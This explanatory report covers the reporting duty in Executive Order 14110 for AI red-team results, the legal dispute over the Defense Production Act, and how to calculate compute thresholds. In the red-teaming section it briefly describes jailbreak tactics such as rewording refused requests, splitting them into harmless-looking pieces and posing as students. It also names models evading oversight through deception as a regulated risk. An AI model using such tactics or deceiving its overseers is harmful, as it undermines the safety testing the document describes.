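# Reporting AI red-team results to the US Commerce Department under Executive Order 14110

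## What the 2023 order required, and of whom

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) required the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest AI models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and question industry for national defense. The department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

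Most of the order dealt with matters other than reporting. The White House fact sheet released with it, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists the reporting duty first and also covers privacy, civil rights, health care, jobs, skilled immigration and the government's own use of AI.

### Why the government wanted test results

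A developer can test a new model for months before anyone outside the company can use it. If its staff find in that time that the model is good at breaking into computer systems, the government will probably not learn of it unless the company reports it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau responsible for collecting the reports, explained in the Federal Register (2024) why it wanted them. Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, and BIS expected them to build in the largest models too. An unreliable model could cause accidents in settings where a small error can be fatal, so the government needed to know how developers had tested for reliability. It also wanted to know about developers' cybersecurity, because hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model. Foreign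 adversaries or non-state groups might also use such models to develop weapons, so BIS wanted to know about any dangerous capabilities that developers had found.

Outside experts put more weight on the difficulty of predicting when a new AI ability will appear. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) is a clause-by-clause commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In it, Caleb Withers observed that disputes over AI regulation often come down to how soon people expect acute national security threats. He argued that better testing would let the government respond in proportion to the evidence. In the same commentary, Bill Drexel recalled that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had told a Senate committee in July 2023 that AI might greatly speed up work on biological weapons within two to three years.

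The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines AI red-teaming as organized testing to find weaknesses in an AI system, most often done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. For example, a developer may want to know whether its chatbot would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Testers pose as the amateur and ask for help directly. If the chatbot refuses, they reword the request, break it into harmless-looking pieces or pretend to be students. Specialists then judge whether the answers would help a real amateur more than a textbook would. If so, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, then run the test again. Section 4.2(a) covered both the test results and these fixes.

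### What companies had already promised

Some developers had agreed to do such testing before the order existed. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of voluntary commitments, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) summarized under the headings of safety, security and trust. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items. The companies promised to red-team their models inside and outside the company, with particular attention to:

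- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- a model's use of tools and its ability to control physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

They also promised to guard their unreleased model weights, to pay or reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish a report on each significant new model. The commitments that concerned models applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market.

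The companies promised much less about telling the government what they found. They would "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments through a forum they would set up or join. Their public reports were to include safety evaluations, but companies had to include findings about dangerous capabilities only if they could publish them responsibly. A government that relied on those reports could therefore miss the results that mattered most for security.

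The White House presented the commitments as a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and the White House called the commitments a bridge to government action in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

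*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores show how little an outsider could check, but they don't prove that security was lax, since a company may have good reason to keep its defenses private and had never promised to publish them. Wang and colleagues attribute the Iack of outside checks to the design of the commitments, which included no mechanism for monitoring whether companies carried them out.

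The order codified only some of the July commitments, although Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* reported that it codified the commitments. Section 4.2(a) covered testing and the protection of weights, and required companies to report on both to the government. It left out the promises on rewards for reporting flaws and on research into societal risks.

### Section 4.2(a), item by item

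The order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, the order's term for large general models with dangerous abilities. Companies were to report on three items "on an ongoing basis".

Item (A) required a company to report any current or planned activity to train, develop or produce such a model, along with the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the training process from sophisticated threats. Because the item covered plans, the government would learn of a model before it could be tested.

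Item (B) required companies to report who owned a model's weights, who possessed them, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. Weights are the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's control.

Item (C) required companies to report how a finished model had performed in relevant red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce Department agency). They also had to describe what they had done to meet their safety objectives, including any fixes that improved the model's performance on the tests.

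NIST had 270 days to write its guidance, six months longer than the secretary had to start collecting reports. For the time in between, the order named the subjects itself. Companies had to include the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four matters:

- whether the model lowers the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
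- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it can replicate itself or spread

The resemblance to the July commitments is close, though chemical and radiological risks have gone from the list, and so have bias and discrimination.

The interim wording applied only to tests that a company had run, so a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no result to report. The law firm Covington summarized the order as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting, but section 4.2(a) contains no separate command to test. The fact sheet also overstated the duty by saying that companies would have to give the government the results of "all red-team safety tests". The order covers only "relevant" tests under NIST's guidance and, until that guidance existed, tests on the four subjects above.

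Section 4.2(a)(ii) separately required any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Such a cluster was a set of networked machines above a certain peak speed. The requirement applied even to owners who trained no models of their own, and it did not cover test results.

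Section 4.2(a) required companies to notify the government, but not to get its approval before releasing a model. Paul Scharre of CNAS, who pointed this out, also noted that the order did not say what would happen if officials thought a company's safety measures were inadequate.

### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

"Dual-use" ordinarily describes goods with both civilian and military uses. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model has five parts. The model must

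1. have learned from broad data;
2. generally use self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its data and needs no human labels;
3. contain at least tens of billions of parameters;
4. be applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
5. show high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does.

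The order gives three examples of the last part. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across many targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. In November 2023, Scharre called all three somewhat speculative but noted early signs of such abilities in the best models of the day.

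Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, so a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent still met it even if the developer had trained the model to refuse. Scharre gave the technical reason: a foundation model may cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but someone with access to it can often remove its refusals with a few hundred dollars' worth of further training.

The definition is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it exists. Covington advised companies to ask the government how it would decide. The order dealt with the difficulty by letting the secretary of commerce set technical conditions, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. Until the secretary did so, default thresholds applied, chiefly one based on the total number of arithmetic operations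 used in training.

### Who did what

In an earlier order, Executive Order 13603, the president had delegated the relevant Defense Production Act powers to the Commerce Department, which had passed them on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS used section 705 of the act, which lets the government demand information from companies. NIST was to write the guidelines for red-teaming, but section 4.2(a) gave it no role in collecting the results. The developer ran the tests, recorded its fixes and reported the results.

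Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) predicted that the duty would fall on companies like OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

### The separate plan for cloud providers

Sections 4.2(c) and (d) of the 2023 order set out a separate reporting plan, easily confused with the developers' duty, for US companies that rent out computing power over the internet. The order calls these companies Infrastructure as a Service providers. Section 4.2(c) told the secretary of commerce to propose regulations requiring providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to pass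 on the same information. Under section 4.2(d), providers would also have to make sure those resellers verified the identity of their foreign customers.

Under this plan, the model's developer would report nothing, and no one would share test results. Tim Fist of CNAS explained that the government wanted to find out whether any foreign developers renting from US cloud firms were training dual-use foundation models. He noted that US firms held at least 70% of the cloud market and that many foreign developers rented from them. He also pointed out that the default trigger required both a large training run and a large cluster, so a foreign customer could avoid a report by training on a smaller cluster for longer.

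The cloud provisions also had a different legal basis. In his letter to the speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden based them on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that dates from 2015. Covington attributed them to the DPA, which does not fit the order's text. BIS proposed the cloud regulations on 29 January 2024, three days after it issued the survey to developers. According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*, the regulations also carried out a January 2021 cybersecurity order. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed them as a proposal in March 2025.

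Concern about rented computing power has outlasted the order. In November 2026, BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, this time under export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

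### Timeline of the reporting duty

The duty on developers lasted less than fifteen months. The Federal Register gives the dates of the survey and the proposal, and a later White House notice on the cyber emergency gives the date of the revocation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with the reporting duty in section 4.2(a) |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS issues a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models |
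| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes its proposed rule for quarterly reporting |
| 11 October 2024 | The period for public comments on the proposed rule ends |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148; BIS has issued no final rule |

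## Finding the legal power to demand test results

An executive order instructs federal agencies, so it can't by itself make a private company hand over its test results. The Commerce Department needs a power granted by statute to do that, and in 2023 Congress had passed no law on reporting tests of advanced AI models. The Biden administration therefore relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed during the Korean War.

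### From the president to BIS

Section 705 of the act authorizes the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can also require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the act. The section expressly covers information for studies of how well the US industrial base can support the national defense. The industrial base is roughly the companies, plants and workers that supply the country's defense needs. BIS quoted both passages in the Federal Register as the authority for its proposed rule.

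The act's definition of national defense extends well beyond the armed forces. It covers programs for

- military and energy production or construction
- military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries
- homeland security
- stockpiling and space
- preparation for natural disasters and other emergencies
- the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure

as well as activities directly related to most of these.

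In 1950 the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" covered only military and atomic energy operations, according to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University that disputes the legality of the 2023 order. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to written testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2025), a broader definition also broadens the purposes for which a president may use the act.

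Critical infrastructure is the most useful item for a government seeking information about AI. The act defines it as physical or "cyber-based" systems so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, including economic security and public health or safety. The 2023 order used almost the same list of harms to define a dual-use foundation model. A model that can break into computer systems on its own could therefore be a national defense matter because it threatens infrastructure, even if nobody regards the model itself as infrastructure.

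Section 705 gives its powers to the president. Executive Order 13603 of March 2012 delegated them to the Commerce Department, long before the government applied them to AI. President Trump amended the 2012 order twice in 2026. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) describes the second change, which lets Interior and Energy use certain DPA powers over energy independently.

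BIS's regulations on industrial base surveys are in part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS sent the January 2024 survey to AI developers without writing a new regulation, which the words "or otherwise" in section 705 appear to allow. The proposed rule would have added an ongoing reporting duty to part 702, which already treats survey answers as confidential.

### What earlier surveys were for

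The government has mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), an article for the Institute for Law & AI. For each study, BIS sends companies a questionnaire, analyzes the answers and writes a long assessment of the industry. It had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

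BIS still conducts such surveys. In November 2026 Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) to learn which costs and delays in qualifying parts are limiting its use in the defense industry.

President George H. W. Bush objected even to ordinary surveys under section 705. After signing a renewal of the act in 1992, two years before the AI assessment, he said that using the section to collect industrial base data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses.

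Some critics of the 2023 order didn't know this history. At a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on 21 March 2024, transcribed in *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Representative Tim Burchett asked two witnesses whether the government had ever used the DPA to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said he knew of no case. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, had heard of the recent request to AI developers but knew of nothing earlier.

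The critics were wrong about the surveys, but Chilson's narrower claim is harder to dismiss. He said the government had never used the DPA for a regulatory purpose such as making a technology safer. Bullock, who defends the proposed rule, agrees that it would have departed from past practice. Earlier surveys covered a limited period and produced a single picture of an industry. The rule would have let BIS collect information indefinitely and change its questions as AI changed.

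### Did BIS's reasons justify asking for red-team results?

BIS gave four reasons for needing information about dual-use foundation models. Some support a demand for red-team results much better than others.

BIS first addressed the supply of such models. Governments and industries around the world were building them into their defense systems, it argued, and American defense manufacturers would have to do the same to remain competitive. The DPA treats US industry's international competitiveness as part of its ability to support the national defense. BIS therefore wanted to know how many US companies were developing these models, planned to develop them, or had the necessary hardware, so the government could decide whether to stimulate development.

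Industrial base surveys traditionally ask about supply. Concern about supply justifies counting developers and computing clusters, and perhaps asking what each model can do, but it is a poor reason to ask whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon.

The argument from reliability comes closer to justifying the demand, since test results could help the government judge which models the defense industry could use. But a manufacturer that wants to put a model into a missile launcher needs to know how often the model fails at that job, and the order's four interim subjects (biological weapons, software exploits, influencing events through tools, and self-replication) mostly concern what a model can do when it works.

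BIS's concern about attacks on the models themselves supports the order's demands about the training process and the model weights. It would also support some red-teaming, such as tests that hide instructions in a document to see whether the model follows them. The order's interim list did not name such tests.

BIS tied the red-team results to its last reason, the danger that foreign adversaries or non-state groups would use the models to develop weapons. The results would help the government decide whether to invest in the defense industry to counteract a dangerous capability, or whether developers needed better safeguards against theft and misuse. If a developer found that its model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, the government might pay for more vaccine production or better detectors before similar models became common. The DPA has funded purchases of that sort.

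This reason fits the tests much better than the other three do. But its link to the defense industry is indirect, because the tests measure a danger and the industry matters only because it might supply the remedy. BIS's best reason for wanting red-team results was therefore the one least related to production, and most legal critics of the order argued that the DPA was about production.

### The case against

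Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired the March 2024 hearing, called the use of the DPA "executive overreach" and said it appeared to be illegal. She cited a letter that 20 state attorneys general had sent to the secretary of commerce the month before.

**An emergency law in peacetime.** Mace described the DPA as a source of extraordinary powers for war or national emergency. She said that the country was not at war and that if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had no natural end. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the proposed rule, similarly arguing that AI was not an emergency that could warrant such measures. It said the government should work with companies instead.

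The wording of the Defense Production Act goes against the argument that it applies only in emergencies. Mehra, who criticizes the order, quotes the act's aim of meeting defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Section 705 doesn't require the president to declare an emergency before asking for information.

A bill now before Congress would add an emergency requirement to another part of the Defense Production Act, but not to section 705. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would let a president use Title I, which gives government contracts priority over other orders, only in a declared emergency or disaster.

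A more serious objection was that the reporting requirement had no link to defense production. Chilson told the subcommittee that the Defense Production Act is meant to address threats to industry's ability to supply what the country needs. He said that the United States led the world in AI and had no shortage of it, and that reporting would not produce any more. When Burchett asked what goods the order directed companies to produce, Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information." The attorneys general argued that the act allowed the government to promote production, but not to act as gatekeeper for a new technology.

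Mehra concedes that section 705 is broad but argues that the president may use it only to enforce or administer the act, whose purpose is to make sure that critical goods and services are available for national defense. Mehra relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed an order President Bill Clinton had issued under a procurement law. That law also gave the president wide discretion, yet the court required a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the law's purposes.

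Mehra argues that an AI order under the DPA must have a concrete connection to defense capabilities, address specific rather than speculative threats, and impose only measures tied to tangible defense needs. Mehra adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA*, judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in general statutory language.

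Parts of this argument do not apply to section 4.2(a). Mehra cites passages on labeling, bias and lost jobs to argue that the order used the DPA against "generic societal harms". Those passages come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, while the interim list in section 4.2(a) covered dangerous abilities. The major questions argument also seems weak, because the duty was to report tests that a company had already run, and BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds. Mehra expects compliance to be costly but gives no dollar figures.

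Mehra also accepts that a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which is close to BIS's last reason. The remaining disagreement is largely about how closely the government must connect each question to a defense need. BIS said that test results would inform investment decisions, but it didn't explain how a finding about self-replication, for example, would change what the government bought.

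Some of the testimony described a harsher duty than the order imposed. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told the subcommittee that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming, which Section 4.2(a) did not require. She also said the order signaled to innovators that they should seek permission first, but the section did not require permission either.

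The proposed rule had no end date, and BIS described its purpose as an ongoing assessment of the AI industry to inform government policy. Mehra thought the order's information demands looked like preparation for future regulation.

Mace asked the witnesses whether the government could use the same justification to demand sensitive plans from companies in any emerging field. Thierer and Huddleston said yes, and Chilson said that the order offered "no limiting principle". If almost every important technology affects national security, and section 705 reaches everything that affects national security, the government could question almost any industry indefinitely. The fourth witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, did not propose a limit either, but replied that Congress could set one through legislation.

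Huddleston and Chilson objected that the order bypassed Congress. Huddleston said it arrived while committees in both chambers were still debating what AI rules the country needed. Chilson counted 28 AI bills before Congress and said the Defense Production Act did not allow the president to "skip ahead".

Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, answered that Congress was not doing its job. It had passed 31 laws that session, about half of them to name post offices, but none of the 28 AI bills. He argued that when one branch of government fails to act, the others have to.

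Connolly may well have been right about why the White House acted, but inaction by Congress doesn't give a president new powers. Mehra cites *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court rejected President Harry Truman's view that he had the authority to take control of steel mills during the Korean War. Anyone defending the reporting duty has to show that Congress had already granted the power in section 705.

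### The case for

Bullock bases that defense on the text of the act. Nothing in it indicates that a survey must be a single event, or that the government may use the act only to increase defense production. The definition of national defense covers many non-military matters, and Congress has repeatedly expanded it. Presidents of both parties have also used DPA powers for other purposes for decades, such as sending natural gas to California during its 2000–2001 energy crisis and stopping Chinese companies from acquiring stakes in US semiconductor firms.

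Bullock also quotes a 2021 paper by James Baker, a former federal judge, on the DPA as a tool for governing AI. Baker predicted that using section 705 to collect information from private AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy", but he thought the section was "clearly written" and the authority strong. Bullock concludes that critics can reasonably call the reporting duty bad policy but will find it much harder to show that it was unlawful.

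The argument from the act's text is stronger than the argument from its past uses. The gas deliveries involved supplying a physical good, and the power to block foreign takeovers comes from a separate 1988 amendment. Neither example involved a demand for safety tests. Mehra also thinks that several recent uses of the act were unlawful, including Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open during the COVID-19 pandemic and Biden's effort to speed up baby formula production.

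The Trump administration has since also interpreted "national defense" very broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants. In October 2026 the president declared shortfalls in energy production a national defense risk, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes administrations of both parties for turning the law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

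These cases make it harder to argue that "national defense" refers only to military needs. They don't resolve the objection about production, because they involve pipelines and power plants, which produce things.

No court ever ruled on the question, but on balance BIS had the better reading of section 705, whose wording is very broad and contains no time limit. Its case was weakest in connecting particular red-team tests to the defense industry.

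### Why no developer sued

Federal courts generally let someone challenge a regulation only if it harms them. The attorneys general and the advocacy groups could write letters and submit comments, but they had no AI models to report. Bullock expected that any lawsuit would have to come from a company the rule covered.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed mandatory reporting itself, nor did any of their competitors. This did not surprise Bullock, since the leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. In its comment on the proposed rule, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI went further and asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to limit what it did with that information.

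In October 2024 Bullock thought the reporting requirements would last unless the next administration dropped them. Trump revoked the 2023 order three months later, before there was a final rule for anyone to challenge.

### Is section 705 still in force?

The DPA has had an expiry date since 1950, so Congress has to keep renewing it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals, and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. The first lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, so the act was not in force during the Gulf War.

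The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the few sections of the act that remain in force when the rest expires, and section 705 is not one of them. Any duty under section 705 therefore depends on Congress renewing the act, so Mace's complaint that the order's powers had no logical end was only partly right.

The act was in force for the whole life of the 2023 order, but since then Congress has renewed it only for short periods.

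| Date | Status of the DPA |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act expires and Congress has not renewed it |
| 12 November 2025 | A stopgap spending law revives the act until 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | The annual defense authorization act extends it to 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Another stopgap law extends it to 11 December 2026 |

An earlier edition of *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) covers the November 2025 renewal, and a later edition covers the December extension. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025) gives the date the November renewal became law. If BIS had issued its rule and the new administration had kept it, the rule would have lost its statutory basis for about six weeks that autumn.

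The latest extension appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the second stopgap law. The Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Section 705 will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts again. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Congress still had not settled the year's spending bills in late November.

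The DPA Modernization Act would renew the DPA for longer, until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The House bill would keep the power to demand information and raise the maximum fine for refusing from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also bar the president from using that power to obtain sensitive personal information. A new subcommittee would study how emerging technologies affect the national defense, and AI is among the fields it would have to consider.

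## Working out whether a model or cluster had to be reported

Nobody can measure the abilities of a model that is still being planned, so the 2023 order set default thresholds that a company could check with arithmetic. The thresholds were for a model's training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train it, and for a computing cluster's peak speed.

### The thresholds in the order and in the proposed rule

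In September 2024, BIS proposed keeping the main thresholds and changing some of their conditions. The table compares the White House text of the order with the proposal in the Federal Register.

| | 2023 order, section 4.2(b) | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run using more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey, at the same threshold |
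| Cluster: peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Cluster: network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster: location | A single datacenter | No condition |

The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Both integer operations and floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) count toward it.

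Under the order, a company with machines in two datacenters could treat them as two clusters, even if it used them together. The largest developers were already training that way. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the computing power for that model "was not available as part of one cluster" and that OpenAI had to train across several. The proposed text dropped the location condition, so machines at different sites could form one cluster if fast enough links joined them. But it still referred to "data center networking", so a company with fast links between two sites would have had to ask BIS whether those links counted.

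BIS did not explain the changes. Dropping the location condition would have made more clusters reportable, while raising the network speed threshold and excluding sparsity from the computing power calculation would have exempted some.

The proposed duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. BIS's definition of a company included universities and research centers, although few could afford a training run of this size. A Chinese company training a model in China did not have to report it.

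The proposed trigger was compute alone. A company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a weather model would have had to notify BIS, even if the model had no apparent dangerous use. The definition of a dual-use foundation model mattered only at the next step, when BIS sent its questions. The regulation itself would have applied to "any AI model training run", although BIS's introduction to the rule used the narrower-sounding phrase "a dual-use foundation model training run".

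### Counting the operations in a training run

The usual way to estimate training compute starts from the size of the model and the amount of data. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, gives the formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation*:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each of its parameters and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backward through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter. This takes about twice as many operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

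Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published the details. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B therefore used a little over a third of the 10^26 operations that would have made it reportable. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach that threshold with a model of the same size.

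"Mixture of experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the developer should count only these active parameters in the formula.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of the run in seconds, and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed the chips achieve in practice. A developer can measure its own utilization, but outsiders usually have to guess it. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large runs.

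Engineers often treat a multiplication followed by an addition as a single step, a "multiply-accumulate". In a note to its proposed rule, BIS said this should count as two operations, in line with industry practice. A company that counted it as one would halve its total, so a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would look like 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, and seem exempt.

A developer could also undercount the computing power used in training by stopping at the end of pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. During the later stages, called post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on selected examples or uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and it named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example.

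When Biden signed the order, leaving out these later stages would hardly have changed the total. Most language models then used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found ways to make much better use of post-training, which produced "reasoning models" that work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, but did not expect that growth to last much more than a year.

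Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the order's threshold. The result is less clear under the proposed rule, which applied the threshold to a "training run". BIS did not explain whether two stages, perhaps months apart, counted as one run. A company could have argued that neither stage reached 10^26, but it was more cautious to add them together.

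BIS also did not say how to count compute when a large model generates the training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. If so, some small models would have been far above the threshold.

### Measuring a cluster

To apply the cluster threshold, a company needed to know the peak speed of its chips. Nvidia's H100, which many of the largest clusters of the period used, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and 1,979 trillion at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Precision is the number of binary digits used to store each number, and using fewer digits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact.

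- At 16-bit precision: 10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips
- At 8-bit precision: 10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips

Neither the order nor the proposed rule specified a numerical precision. Both referred to a cluster's theoretical maximum computing capacity for training AI. Developers can do at least some training at 8-bit precision, so it was safer to use the lower number of chips needed to reach the threshold at that precision.

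The choice of precision mattered for at least one real cluster. Colossus, the computer that Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its Grok models, had around 100,000 H100 chips, according to Shilov's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Its peak speed was 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which was 1% below the threshold, but almost twice the threshold at 8-bit precision. xAI's planned expansion to 200,000 chips would have put Colossus over the threshold at either precision.

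Sparsity could cause an error of the same size. Some chips can skip certain multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed this allows, which is double the ordinary speed on the H100. An owner who used the advertised 16-bit speed would think that 51,000 H100s reached the threshold, when it would take 101,000 under the proposed rule.

The easiest mistake was to confuse a total number of operations with a speed. The model threshold was a total of 10^26 operations, while the cluster threshold was a speed of 10^20 operations per second. The abbreviations add to the confusion because FLOP usually means one floating-point operation, while FLOPS can mean either several operations or operations per second. Specialists make this mistake too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds as often measured in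 operations per second, but then lists totals.

Dividing the total by the speed gives the time a run takes. At full speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. At a utilization of 30–50% it would need between 23 and 39 days. (Utilization matters only for the run. The cluster threshold uses the theoretical maximum, so an owner could not reduce the figure by pointing out that the machines never reach it.)

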